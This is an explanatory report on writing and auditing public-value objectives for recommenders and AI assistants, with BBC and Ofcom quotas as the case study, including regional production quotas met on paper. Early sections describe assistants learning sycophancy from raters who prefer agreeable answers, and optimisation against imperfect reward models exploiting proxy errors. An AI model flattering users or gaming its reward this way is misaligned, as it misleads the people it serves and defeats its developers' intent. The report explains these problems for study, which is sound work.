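# Specifying and auditing non-commercial objectives for recommender systems and AI assistants

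## What it means to optimise for public value

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, such as posts in a social media feed, programmes on a streaming homepage or articles beneath a news story. An AI assistant is a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Each has an objective, the quantity its builders try to increase. For most commercial recommenders, that quantity is engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time, shares and return visits. Companies take this behaviour as a sign that people value what they see. Developers train assistants partly on ratings of their answers, so the rater's approval plays a similar role.

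Public value means benefit to people as citizens and to society, as distinct from revenue or usage. Examples include voters understanding what their government is doing and people seeing their own region's affairs on screen. Few people object to this aim in principle, but it is difficult to write a specification that states what the system should aim for and what it must not do. It is also difficult for an outsider to audit the result against that specification.

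### Where the objective sits in a recommender

A large service holds far more items than it can examine closely each time a page loads, so it narrows them down in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, describes the usual three. Candidate generation selects a small set of possibly relevant items from a catalogue that may contain billions. Scoring applies a heavier model to each candidate, typically to maximise clicks or the time a user spends. Re-ranking then reorders the scored list for another aim, such as diversity, fairness or revenue. Some companies use more stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service with more than 100 million daily users, goes from 8,000 candidates to 3,000, then to 500, 100, 10 and finally 6, according to *UniRec* (2026).

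The scoring step usually holds the main objective. Disney+ scores each title on its homepage for predicted engagement and for how long that engagement will last, as *DRanker* (2026) explains. The social network X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published a fuller description of its "For You" feed. A model predicts the probability that a given user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking it, replying, sharing it, blocking its author and reporting it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

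score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocking and reporting carry negative weights. A later adjustment lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that no single account fills the feed.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the probabilities in this formula from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts that the company can compare with what users then do. The weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. The weights Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, which reduced a reply to 5.0. Experiments can help a company choose between 13.5 and 5.0, but only after it has decided what the experiments should improve.

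An item left out at the candidate stage cannot be recommended later, which is easy to overlook because nothing at that stage looks like a goal. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026), in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, reordered product recommendations to favour goods with a lower carbon footprint, but could choose only from the 100 products per user that an ordinary engagement model had already picked. A broadcaster that adds a public aim at the re-ranking step faces the same limit.

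### Where it sits in an assistant

An assistant composes its answer instead of ordering a list, so developers have to build the objective in during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common method. The assistant answers prompts, and a second model, called the reward model, scores each answer as a stand-in for human preference. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the underlying ratings can come from people, other AI models or automatic checks.

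Developers set an AI assistant's objective when they choose the raters, write the raters' instructions and decide which checks count. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the assistant learns to agree, a failure that researchers call sycophancy. After training, the objective is much harder to find than in a feed. X's reply weight is a number in a file, whereas an assistant's learned preferences are spread across the model's parameters.

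### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks, viewing time and reward-model scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Public bodies have long struggled with a related distinction between outputs (what an organisation produces) and outcomes (what changes as a result). *Creating and Measuring Public Service Value*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, uses schools as its example. The number of children who pass an exam is an output, while whether they go on to further education and stay employable is an outcome, which is much harder to establish. For a broadcaster, hours of news are an output and what viewers know about the world is an outcome. Outputs are tempting proxies because an organisation can count and control them.

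A proxy can track a goal well until someone starts to maximise the proxy. Suppose that the articles people read to the end are, on average, the better ones. A publisher who orders staff to maximise completed reads may still get shorter articles rather than better ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and goal in existing data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. Anyone who adopts a proxy therefore has to test it under the optimisation pressure it will face in use.

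This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts this history and applies the law to AI benchmarks.

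Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some proxies remain useful when optimised. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works out when, by comparing extreme values of the true goal with extreme errors in the proxy. If exceptionally good items are more common than exceptionally large errors, picking the top scorers keeps finding good items. As large errors become relatively more common, the top of the list fills with items whose scores overstate their quality. Selecting more strictly then becomes useless and, past a further point, harmful. Something like this happens with assistants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose work is summarised in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance, as measured by a stronger reward model.

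This can happen without bad faith, because a program that searches enough options will find the errors by itself. Metric gaming is the narrower case in which someone raises the metric without serving its purpose.

### Three ways to write the aim down

The simplest way to give a recommender a public aim is to add a weighted term to its score. Take an invented example with three programmes. Let p be the probability that a user clicks and v a rating of public value between 0 and 1, awarded by a panel. The system ranks by

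score = p + λv

where λ (lambda) sets how much value counts against clicks. At λ = 0.5, a full point of value is worth as much as 50 percentage points of click probability.

| Programme | p | v | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.5, drama re-rated to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| News explainer | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Local documentary | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

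The order is drama, explainer, documentary at λ = 0.2 and the reverse at λ = 0.5. All the changes in order happen between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4, so a modest change in λ can reorder a homepage.

If the drama's maker persuades the panel that the series has started a national conversation, and the panel raises its rating from 0.2 to 0.7, the drama returns to the top with a score of 0.65. Any rating above 0.46 would have been enough. Giving value more weight does little to correct this, because the drama keeps first place with its new rating until λ passes 1.1. A higher λ also makes lobbying more worthwhile, since each tenth of a point on the rating then adds more to the score, so both the weight and the ratings need protection.

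Vestrum and colleagues tested a version of this formula on Amazon review data, replacing the bonus for public value with a penalty for carbon. For two of their three recommendation models, they could typically cut the average estimated footprint of recommended products by 70 to 86 per cent while ranking accuracy fell by no more than 5 per cent. With the third model, the same limit on lost accuracy allowed a cut of only 7.6 per cent in electronics. So a value of λ that suits one catalogue and model may not suit any other. The formula's great merit is that anyone who can see λ can see the trade-off the operator chose.

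Another weakness of a weighted sum is that a surplus of one ingredient makes up for a lack of another, so an item with no public value can still rank highly if it is likely enough to be clicked. A hard constraint or quota prevents this. If the first slot must go to a programme with a value rating of at least 0.5, the original drama cannot have it at any click probability, and with λ at zero the explainer ranks first. X applies a hard constraint to age. Before scoring posts, its ranking pipeline drops any older than 48 hours, however popular they might have been.

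Li and Gao compared adjusting weights with applying a threshold in a simulation of Twitter's 2023 algorithm, calibrated on about 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They aimed to reduce the exposure of posts that link to low-credibility websites relative to posts that link to mainstream news. Of the 2,083 weight settings they tested, 74.3 per cent increased that relative exposure instead. A threshold rule worked better. It marks down any post whose predicted replies and quotes are too low, so likes and reposts alone are not enough for a high score. At demanding settings, it lowered the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8 per cent. The rule is softer than a true quota because it reduces scores without excluding any posts. It also relies on another proxy, treating replies as a sign of thought. Replies do indicate thought in this data, but users who knew the rule could provoke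 people into replying, and the simulation does not model users who adapt.

A constraint does not reward a system for doing better than the minimum, and it shifts the argument to what qualifies. In the example, the drama's maker only needs to get the rating above 0.5 or have the series reclassified.

The remaining option is to have people approve or refuse a new service, a new version of an algorithm or a particular item. The BBC adopted a procedure of this kind for new services, the Public Value Test, in 2007. *The BBC and "public value"* (Collins, 2007) reports that the BBC's director of strategy expected the test to involve a good deal of judgement, "not the application of an algorithm". Reviewers can consider things that nobody thought to measure, and they can recognise a misleading sales pitch, although they can also be fooled by one, as the imaginary panel was. They cannot inspect every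 item in a large catalogue, and two panels may disagree. An outsider can ask for the reasons behind a decision but cannot recompute it.

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recommending With, Not For* that a recommender's designers usually set both its goals and the tests of its success, while users appear mainly as sources of behavioural data. They argue that users, creators and others whom the system affects should help define its social aim and how to measure it. This would still require judgement, but it would make it harder for an operator to choose a definition that makes its system look good.

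### Three questions for an auditor

An audit can ask whether the system followed its rule, whether the metric measures the aim, and whether the system caused the effect. Each question requires different evidence, and a system can pass on one while failing on the others. In the example, an auditor who receives λ, the click predictions and the panel's ratings can recompute the drama's 0.65 and confirm that the program followed its specification, even though the homepage is worse than before.

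Outsiders can find it hard to establish even whether a system complies with the rule. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the company's 2025 code release, about 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision back from the finished timeline to its source. They found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something absent from the release. One involved the 30 ranking weights, which all had a default of 0.0 because X sets the working values elsewhere. The auditors could therefore see which kinds of engagement the system predicts, but not which it rewards. The 48-hour limit, by contrast, was fully visible, and a fixed rule is generally easier to check than a tunable weight. Files that the 2025 feed no longer used also contained 36 references to missing parameters, which a less careful audit would have reported as gaps in the live system.

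X's publication of weights in August 2026 provides some of this information for its newer system. But outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes. After the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms change their weights frequently and that publication may help people game the ranking.

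Code alone cannot show whether the metric measures the aim, so an auditor needs independent evidence about the aim, such as a second panel's ratings or a test of what viewers have learned. Vestrum and colleagues could gather such evidence on a small scale because 866 products had footprints from proper life-cycle studies. They hid those figures and had a language model estimate them. For the consumer products in that set, the rank correlation between the estimates and the life-cycle figures was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The large carbon savings are savings in estimated carbon, so the true savings could be quite different even if the program applied its formula flawlessly.

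Establishing that a recommender caused an outcome is harder still. If people who use the reordered homepage know more about politics, perhaps the homepage informed them, or perhaps well-informed people like that sort of homepage. An A/B test can separate these explanations because it assigns users at random to different versions. Tests on stored data can't do this, since past behaviour doesn't show how people would respond to a list they never saw. But A/B tests compare individuals over weeks or months, so they can miss effects on some public aims, such as a shared national debate, that concern everyone at once and leave no unaffected group for comparison.

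### Moore's idea and the broadcasters

The phrase "public value" comes from Mark Moore of Harvard's Kennedy School, whose 1995 book *Creating Public Value* proposed that the purpose of government managers is to create it, much as business managers create private value. Moore conceded that they "cannot know for sure what that is". The book offered a test for strategies instead of a definition. A strategy must aim at something valuable, have legitimacy and political support, and be feasible. A 2002 paper for the UK Cabinet Office helped to bring the idea to Britain. Collins describes its appeal there to people tired of targets that led to "hitting the target but missing the point". Critics replied that officials cannot define the public good in advance, as the idea asked them to, and that it also asked them to usurp the role of elected governments. Kattel and Gronchi (2025), in *Public Design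 Evidence Review*, find that research still offers no definitive way to measure public value.

Public service broadcasters, which have a legal duty to serve the public and are usually funded by a fee or tax, faced this problem long before it was called optimising for public value, in the BBC's case from the 1920s. A company can look at its sales, but British households with a television had to pay for the BBC whether they watched it or not, so payment was no measure of how well it served them. Voters could not steer it through politicians without endangering its editorial independence, its freedom to decide what to publish without direction from government, owners or funders. Collins concludes that viewers could not hold it to account by leaving or by voting. The BBC had audience figures, but if it had pursued only those, it would have had trouble explaining why it needed public money, especially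 after commercial television arrived in 1955. It had to state what else it was for, as its charter now does in a list of public purposes, and find evidence that it was achieving it. Public service broadcasters have spent longer than any other kind of media organisation trying to turn such statements into schedules, targets and, more recently, recommendation algorithms.

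## How the BBC's remit became licence conditions, metrics and recommendations

The *BBC Charter*, which runs until 31 December 2027, gives the corporation the mission "to act in the public interest, serving all audiences". It must do so with impartial, high-quality and distinctive services that inform, educate and entertain. Five public purposes fill this out:

1. impartial news and information, so that people can understand and engage with the world
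2. support for learning at all ages
3. creative, high-quality and distinctive output
4. serving and representing communities in every nation and region, and supporting the creative economy there
5. reflecting the United Kingdom, its culture and its values abroad

These purposes cover both the BBC's output and its intended effects on the audience. The first ends with the hope that people will "participate in the democratic process, at all levels, as active and informed citizens", which is an ambitious outcome. The third is mostly about output. Under it, the BBC should also take creative risks "even if not all succeed", which makes targets awkward to set.

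Article 6 lists the purposes without ranking them or attaching measures to them. The BBC's Board must adopt performance measures for its UK services and, where appropriate, targets. The Charter also protects the BBC's independence in editorial and creative decisions, so whoever sets measures for the purposes has to avoid dictating programmes.

### The BBC Trust's licences and tests

The previous charter, in force from January 2007, created the BBC Trust, a body within the BBC but separate from its management. The Trust issued a service licence for each television channel, radio station and online service. Each licence stated what the service was for, what it could spend and what it had to provide, often in hours or percentages. The Trust reviewed every service at least once every five years.

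It judged them by four criteria that BBC management had put forward in 2004: reach, quality, impact and value for money. Reach was the share of the population that used a service in an average week. For quality, the BBC relied heavily on a panel whose members marked the programmes they had seen or heard out of ten. Impact was supposed to show whether a programme served a public purpose, and the BBC measured it mainly through survey questions, such as whether viewers felt they had learned something. The usual measure of value for money was cost per user hour, the cost of a service divided by the total hours people spent with it.

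Chasing ratings was less likely to satisfy all four criteria than to satisfy reach alone. A documentary with a small audience could still score highly for quality, because only people who had chosen to watch it rated it. But a larger audience lowers the cost per user hour. Suppose one service costs £20 million a year and is used for 100 million hours, which is 20p an hour, while another costs £8 million and is used for 10 million hours, which is 80p an hour. The second service costs less in total but looks four times worse value, and the quickest way to improve its figure is to make it more popular. Impact was the criterion closest to the Charter's aims, but it had the weakest evidence, because people who feel they have learned something may not have.

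The Trust applied the public value test to significant proposed changes to services. It assessed the proposal's public value, while Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, produced a market impact assessment of the likely effect on competitors. The Trust then published a provisional decision, consulted on it and decided whether the likely public value justified any likely harm to the market.

The test did change proposals. In April 2007 the Trust approved the catch-up service that became BBC iPlayer, but let users keep downloaded programmes for only 30 days instead of the 13 weeks that management wanted. It also kept classical music out of the BBC's planned audio downloads, to protect companies that sold recordings. In 2009 it refused a £68 million plan for local news video online because of the threat to local newspapers. The harm in such cases could be measured in competitors' lost revenue,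 but the benefit had no natural unit, so weighing the two was a matter of judgement. Such judgements can also date quickly. In 2015 the Trust let management move the youth channel BBC Three from television to online. The channel returned to television in February 2022, after a competition assessment listed among the decisions in Ofcom's *Operating Framework for the BBC* (2024).

Under the present Charter, the Board must assess the public value and competitive impact of any material change to the public services. Ofcom reviews these changes under guidance that it updated with effect from 16 June 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). The limit to "material" changes matters for software because a company can revise a recommender every few weeks. A series of small revisions may alter what people see more than a new channel would, even if no single revision looks material.

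### Ofcom's operating licence

Ofcom took over as the BBC's regulator on 3 April 2017, according to its *Holding the BBC to account for delivering for audiences* (2017), and that October it issued a single operating licence for all the BBC's UK public services. The BBC's agreement with the government required the first licence to seek to raise the BBC Trust's standards for distinctive output, as Ofcom noted in a later version of the licence. Most of the enforceable conditions were quotas, which set minimum amounts of particular content on particular services. Ofcom set the quotas at levels that reflected the BBC's output in 2017, according to its *Modernising the BBC's Operating Licence* (2023). They therefore protected an existing schedule and were not estimates of how much news it takes to inform a citizen.

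The current licence dates from 2023 and covers the first four public purposes. Under each purpose, Ofcom sets objectives, which describe what it expects and which it cannot enforce, and then conditions, which it can. For the first purpose, one objective is that audiences should gain a broad understanding of what is happening locally, nationally and in the wider world. Ofcom's *Operating licence for the BBC’s UK Public Services* (2023) attaches conditions such as these:

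| Condition | Service | Wording | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.2 | BBC One | "at least 1,520 hours are allocated to network news programmes" each calendar year, 280 of them at peak times | The schedule, and a definition of a news programme |
| 1.13.1 | Radio 4 | "at least 2,750 hours are allocated to news and current affairs programmes" each financial year, including repeats | The schedule, and a definition of current affairs |
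| 1.3.2 | iPlayer and the audio service BBC Sounds | "ensure that the most recent news programmes are easily discoverable" | Evidence of what users see, and a view on what counts as easy |

The BBC One quota works out at a little over four hours a day, with about 46 minutes at peak times, and the Radio 4 quota at seven and a half hours a day. Anyone could check them against a programme guide. The word "understanding" appears in the objective but in none of these conditions, which are the part that Ofcom can enforce.

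Even a count of hours needs careful drafting. Condition 1.4.2 excludes overnight simulcasts of the BBC News channel. Without that exclusion, three and a half hours of simulcast a night would meet all of the quota except its peak-time portion. The rules must also deal with repeats. Until December 2025, repeats counted towards condition 1.5, which required 106 peak-time hours of current affairs a year across BBC One and BBC Two. Ofcom's *Changes to the BBC’s Operating Licence* (2025) replaced this with 70 hours of first-run original UK programmes and left the annual total at 450 hours. A programme that appears first on iPlayer counts towards the new quota only if BBC One or BBC Two broadcasts it within 24 hours.

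The new rule is a better proxy for fresh journalism, but whether it is stricter or looser in practice depends on how many of the old 106 hours were new. The BBC asked for the change to help it save £700 million by March 2028, so it presumably did not expect to have to make more programmes. The next section covers the production and local radio quotas, where deciding what counts has been harder.

### The partial move away from quotas in 2023

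In the 2023 licence, Ofcom kept more than 70 quotas, over two thirds of the earlier number, including those for news. It replaced quotas for some television and radio genres, and for some original programmes, with general requirements, such as providing a broad range of arts, religion, comedy and children's output. It also brought the BBC's online services fully into the licence for the first time.

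In exchange, the BBC has to report more. Each year it must publish its planned steps alongside its annual plan, then later report whether it took them and explain any significant change. Where Ofcom removed a quota, the BBC still has to publish its planned hours by genre as a non-binding forecast.

The Professional Publishers Association, a trade body for magazine and business publishers, supported the change, arguing that quantitative measures can push the BBC to favour volume over quality. A House of Lords committee pointed to the resources the BBC spent monitoring its many quotas. A few respondents opposed the whole approach as weaker regulation, among them Radiocentre, which represents commercial radio, and the audience group Voice of the Listener & Viewer. The Welsh Government wanted a minimum level of output in each genre as a safeguard. Ofcom refused because a minimum would have restored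 much of what it was trying to remove.

The publishers' point about incentives is a good one, and it applies to any quota on hours. But the replacement also has a weakness, because the BBC now writes part of the standard that Ofcom assesses it against. Ofcom does not approve the annual plan, and a cautious plan is easier to fulfil than an ambitious one. Several respondents also observed that the planning and reporting cycle takes about 18 months, which leaves little time to intervene before a service has changed. Ofcom replies that it monitors the BBC throughout the year and can impose new conditions, including quotas, at short notice.

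That threat probably matters more than the fine. The maximum fine for breaching a condition is £250,000, which goes to the Treasury. Households paid £3.8 billion in licence fees in 2022, so the maximum fine equals about 35 minutes of that income.

Sometimes the 2023 changes traded one public purpose against another. Ofcom cut the share of news and current affairs that Radio 5 Live must broadcast to 70 per cent, so that the station could carry more sport and reach more young people and people on lower incomes. Ofcom accepted less news in the hope of serving "all audiences", as the mission requires. The Charter doesn't specify which purpose should take priority, and a quota can't settle that either, but it can show which one the regulator favoured.

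### What the figures for 2025-26 measure

Ofcom published its latest annual report on the BBC on 19 November 2026. The table combines the licence conditions that Ofcom checks each year with headline figures from RadioToday's *Ofcom warns BBC over trust and major savings* (2026) and Telecompaper's *Ofcom says BBC still meeting public service commitments*.

| Measure | Result for 2025-26 | Kind of evidence |
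|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions, such as hours of news | Met or not met, condition by condition | Mostly output |
| Adults who use the BBC each week | 80% | Use |
| Adults who use the BBC for news each month | 77% | Use |
| BBC share of video viewing at home | About 20% | Use |
| BBC news audiences who rate it highly for accuracy | 65% | Opinion |
| The same, for trustworthiness | 63% | Opinion |
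| The same, for impartiality | 54% | Opinion |

None of these headline figures measures the outcome described in the first public purpose. The 77 per cent who use BBC news may or may not be better informed as a result. People have to encounter a bulletin to learn from it, so use is necessary, but commercial services collect the same kind of evidence.

Usage figures also depend a good deal on how they are collected. The BBC's annual report put its monthly reach in 2025-26 at 94 per cent of adults, according to Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026). Ofcom's figure is weekly, so both can be right. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, contrasted the 94 per cent with the fewer than 80 per cent of households that pay the licence fee, to argue that the funding model needs reform. The weekly figure would have made that gap look very small. The BBC's and Ofcom's figures have also differed over the same period.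 In 2023 the BBC claimed to reach more than 90 per cent of adults every week, while Ofcom's survey put weekly use at about eight in ten.

Changes over time need similar care. Ofcom (2025) reported weekly use of 83 per cent in 2024-25, three points above the latest result. According to Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom broadened the way its news survey asks people to think about "news" in 2025, to include what they come across in passing, and the consumption people reported rose on every platform. A broadcaster with a target for news use would have moved closer to it without publishing any more stories.

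The opinion figures are closer to the Charter's wording, which asks for accurate and impartial news, but they measure people's perceptions of the news. Someone may rate the BBC as partial because it reported something unwelcome and true. A broadcaster under pressure to raise the 54 per cent could avoid contested subjects, and the score might well improve while the public learned less. The results also depend on who is surveyed. The trade publication IBC reported Ofcom's finding from May 2025 that 70 per cent of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy. The 65 per cent for 2025-26 refers to BBC news audiences, which may be a wider group, so the difference doesn't establish that ratings fell.

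Opinion is better evidence for the fourth purpose, because if people in a region feel that BBC programmes misrepresent them, that is part of the failure the Charter is meant to prevent. Ofcom found continuing weaknesses here too. The summaries collected by Ofcom (2023) show that the regulator has struggled for years to get the BBC to explain how it judges its own success. In its report on 2018-19, Ofcom complained that it could hardly assess progress without a clear plan from the BBC. A year later it asked the BBC to explain more clearly how it measures attempts to improve representation.

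The lack of outcome measures matters now because the BBC plans to save £500 million by 2028, with possible cuts of up to 2,000 jobs, and Ofcom has asked it to assess the effects on audiences. Hours and reach will measure how much less the BBC broadcasts and how many people leave. To find out whether those who stay know less about their local council, someone would have to test their knowledge before and after the cuts and compare them with people whose service had not changed.

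### Recommenders without a metric for public value

Like a recommender, a broadcast schedule could introduce viewers to unfamiliar kinds of programme. A scheduler could place one next to a popular programme, and viewers who left the television on would come across it. Ofcom pointed out in its 2023 decision that this method works less well when people choose programmes on demand. Condition 1.3.2 and similar conditions for learning, original UK programmes and regional content therefore require the BBC to make the content they cover "easily discoverable".

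Radiocentre and Voice of the Listener & Viewer asked how Ofcom would know whether the BBC had complied. Ofcom replied that this was a new area of regulation and that its method would evolve. For now, it expects the BBC to explain how it balances editors' choices with personalisation on iPlayer and Sounds. It has also commissioned interviews and similar research on how people find things there. Neither the explanation nor the research gives outsiders a clear test of whether the BBC has complied.

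The BBC's recommender team had the same trouble. It wrote in 2023 that it had no established metrics for the corporation's values, and so no clear quantity for an algorithm to maximise. Its task was in some ways easier than a social media company's, because the BBC commissions or makes everything it recommends and editors have already checked each item. But a selection can go wrong even when every item in it is sound. A recommender might put a sensitive story beside a comedy, suggest an adult programme to a child, or show a football fan so much football that the news never appears.

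In place of a metric, the team used a process:

1. Data scientists compared candidate algorithms on stored data, looking at how well each predicted people's choices and how much of the catalogue it would ever recommend.
2. Editors and product managers from the service, such as iPlayer, helped to choose between them. They might have to decide, for example, whether better predictions were worth a narrower range of programmes.
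3. Editors assembled material intended to cause trouble, including political, legally risky and distressing items, and the team fed it to a prototype.
4. Editors scored the resulting recommendations in an internal web tool and added written comments. Data scientists adjusted the algorithm or added rules that blocked or demoted certain content, and repeated the exercise until the scores reached a threshold.
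5. The team then monitored the system's output before audiences saw it, and released it only if it stayed above a quality threshold for a set number of weeks in a row.

This is a serious attempt to apply editorial judgement to software, but editors can inspect only a sample of the recommendations because each user gets a different list. The larger problem was that, after release, the team judged success by click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed recommendations that users click.

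As a hypothetical example, suppose editors require a score of at least 7 out of 10. Version A scores 7.2 and has a CTR of 4.1 per cent, while version B scores 9.0 and has a CTR of 3.9 per cent. Both meet the editors' threshold, but A does better on CTR, the live measure and the only number on the dashboard. Editors could still argue for B, as the BBC's process allowed, but they would have to argue against the version with the higher CTR. Over many such rounds, the quality of recommendations could drift down towards 7 without anyone deciding that it should.

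Average CTR is also a poor measure for a service with a duty to serve everyone. If a new version raises the rate from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent for 90 per cent of users and halves it to 2.0 per cent for the rest, the average still rises to 4.16 per cent. A commercial service might accept that, but the BBC has to consider which users lose out, and the team acknowledged that it had no good solution.

The team called its use of CTR naive. It recognised that clicks within one visit could favour programmes people already knew about. It considered measuring whether users came back, as Spotify does by estimating how long it will be before someone goes a week without using the service. That would reward a recommender for lasting satisfaction over a quick click, but it still measures engagement. Another idea was to use different rows of a page for different purposes, with one row chosen for the individual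 and another made up of editors' choices ordered by an algorithm. A row reserved for editors works like a quota, although users can scroll past it.

Since 2023, regulation has changed mainly in other areas. Ofcom amended the licence several times up to December 2025, on subjects such as Scottish news, local radio and current affairs, but left condition 1.3.2 unchanged. In November 2026 it published a code of enforceable standards for the BBC's online material, which covers impartiality, accuracy, elections and the protection of children, among other things. Such rules suit complaints about a particular article or video, but the football fan's homepage could meet the accuracy and impartiality standards while showing only football.

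An outsider would need records of what iPlayer displayed to a representative sample of users, including the programmes they ignored, to check that homepage against the first public purpose. The licence requires the BBC to publish the steps it plans to take to make news discoverable, and then to report whether it took them.

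## Broadcasting quotas that were met on paper

British broadcasters and their critics disagree over which television programmes should count as made outside London. The BBC's operating licence requires at least half of its network television hours (programmes for national channels such as BBC One) to qualify as regional productions, and at least 8 per cent to come from Scotland. ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 have regional quotas too. According to Ofcom's *Regional TV production and programming* (2021), the quotas are meant to spread investment and jobs around the country, which should also give viewers a wider range of programmes and perspectives.

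### Two tests out of three

Under Ofcom's *Regional production and regional programme definitions* (2019), a programme broadcast in or after 2021 counts as regional if it meets two of three tests. All three use the M25, the motorway around London, as the boundary.

1. **Base.** The production company manages the programme from a "substantive" base outside the M25. The executives who run the regional business, the senior people on the production and those who seek new commissions normally work there.
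2. **Spend.** At least 70 per cent of the production spending goes to the UK outside the M25. The calculation leaves out on-screen talent, archive material, sports rights, prize money, copyright costs and the production fee.
3. **Talent.** People who normally work outside the M25 account for at least 50 per cent of the cost of off-screen production talent. Freelancers also count if they live outside it.

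If a series costs £10 million and £2 million of that goes on a presenter, prizes and other excluded items, the producer has to spend £5.6 million of the remaining £8 million outside the M25.

Each test is a proxy for something Ofcom wants. The base test is meant to give the industry a permanent presence, the spend test to bring in investment, and the talent test to create jobs at different levels of seniority. To prevent some obvious tricks, Ofcom does not let producers count the cost of transporting a crew from London as regional spending, or count drivers and caterers as production talent. It is more lenient about the base. One person may fill all the required roles in a London company's newly opened regional office, although Ofcom expects more people at an established office.

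Every qualifying programme also needs a nation or region to take the credit. If a programme meets two tests in the same place, that place gets it. Otherwise the credit usually goes to wherever the base is. These are four of Ofcom's own examples:

| Base | Spend | Off-screen talent | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Northern England | Northern England | Northern England |
| Scotland | Northern England | Test not met | Scotland |
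| Midlands and East | Test not met | Several regions | Midlands and East |
| Test not met | Southern England | Northern England | Multi-English region |

Suppose a company with a substantive base in Glasgow makes a series in Manchester with a Manchester crew. Under the top two rows, the series counts towards Northern England. But if the company replaces enough of the crew with Londoners to fail the talent test, the series oddly counts as Scottish, even though no more of the work is done in Scotland.

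Broadcasters also have spending quotas, which rely on the same tests. Once a programme qualifies, the broadcaster's whole contribution to its cost counts towards the quota, including any part the producer spent in London.

### How *The Traitors* became Scottish

*The Traitors* is a BBC reality game show filmed at a castle in the Scottish Highlands. The filming location is not one of the three tests, though it affects where some of the money is spent. Ofcom's register of regional productions for 2022, published in August 2023, listed the first series as Scottish and its producer, Studio Lambert, as having met the base and talent tests in Scotland.

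Ofcom corrected this entry in December 2024 after a spot check, as Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) explains. The register had overstated the Scottish crew for 16 months. The series had its base in Scotland, but it had met the talent test only for the UK outside the M25 as a whole and had not met the spend test at all. The 12 episodes still counted as Scottish, because the base decides where a series counts when it does not meet two tests in any one nation or region. The correction therefore did not reduce the BBC's Scottish total.

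A month later, a LinkedIn post attacking the show's Scottish status went viral. Its central complaint was that most of the staff were based in London (Kahn, 2025, *BBC sets regional production criteria following 'Traitors' row*). This could be true even though Ofcom found the series had passed the talent test, because the test weights people by cost, so a well-paid minority can satisfy it. The test also counts freelancers who live in Brighton as regional, even if they mostly work in London.

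Outsiders can't settle the question. They can see which tests the series passed, but not by how much, because Ofcom refused to release the percentages. The Communications Act generally prevents Ofcom from disclosing such information without the consent of the businesses concerned, here the BBC and Studio Lambert.

Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, conceded that "now and again, we will have productions where the numbers are not perfect". He said the longer-term aim was "absolutely to have local productions". Davie was treating the series as an exception, so it matters how typical it was.

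### Scottish programmes from London companies

Screen Scotland, the national agency for film and television, commissioned the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to examine Ofcom's data for 2014 to 2022. It published the results in 2024 in *New research shows that London-based production companies have delivered majority of Scottish...* The 15 producers with the most episodes credited to Scotland had 7,337 between them. Producers with headquarters in London made 80 per cent of the group's episodes for the BBC and 43 per cent of those for Channel 4, which works under the same rules.

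Critics of the quotas suspect two practices, which they call brass-plating and lift-and-shift. Brass-plating means opening a regional office that is little more than a nameplate, so that a company run from London appears to be based there. Lift-and-shift means moving an existing London production, often with its senior staff, to another area so that it counts there. The move brings some work to the new area, but the company that owns the programme and decides its future may stay in London.

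Sport provided the clearest examples of programmes with little connection to Scotland beyond an office. The production company IMG made 1,066 of the BBC's "Scottish" episodes and another, Sunset+Vine, made 96. Most were coverage of the World Snooker Championship, which takes place in Sheffield, and the World Bowls Championship. Between 2019 and 2022, only 16 per cent of IMG's episodes and 21 per cent of Sunset+Vine's met two or more tests in Scotland. Most of the others were Scottish only because of a branch office. They would still have needed to pass a second test somewhere outside the M25, but Scotland got the credit for work that largely happened elsewhere. Long sporting events also help to meet a quota that counts hours, since a single episode can last for several.

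The 80 per cent figure is easy to misread because Ofcom does not test where a company has its headquarters. A London company can run a large Scottish office that employs local people all year. BBC Studios, the BBC's own production arm, is among the companies in the study that have an office in Scotland but are based elsewhere. Counting episodes also gives a daytime quiz the same weight as an hour of drama. But sport does not explain the result, because the London share of the BBC's episodes would still be about 75 per cent without IMG and Sunset+Vine.

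The comparison with Channel 4 is the best evidence in the study because both broadcasters had the same rules. Those rules allowed the BBC to rely on London companies but did not force it to. Part of the gap may come from the BBC buying far more episodes from these producers than Channel 4 did, including live sport that small Scottish companies might have struggled to supply. David Smith, then Screen Scotland's director, said that the BBC's approach "subverts the purpose of those production quotas". That fairly describes the snooker coverage, but only figures on Scottish spending and employment would show whether it also describes the rest of the 80 per cent.

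### What the quotas achieved

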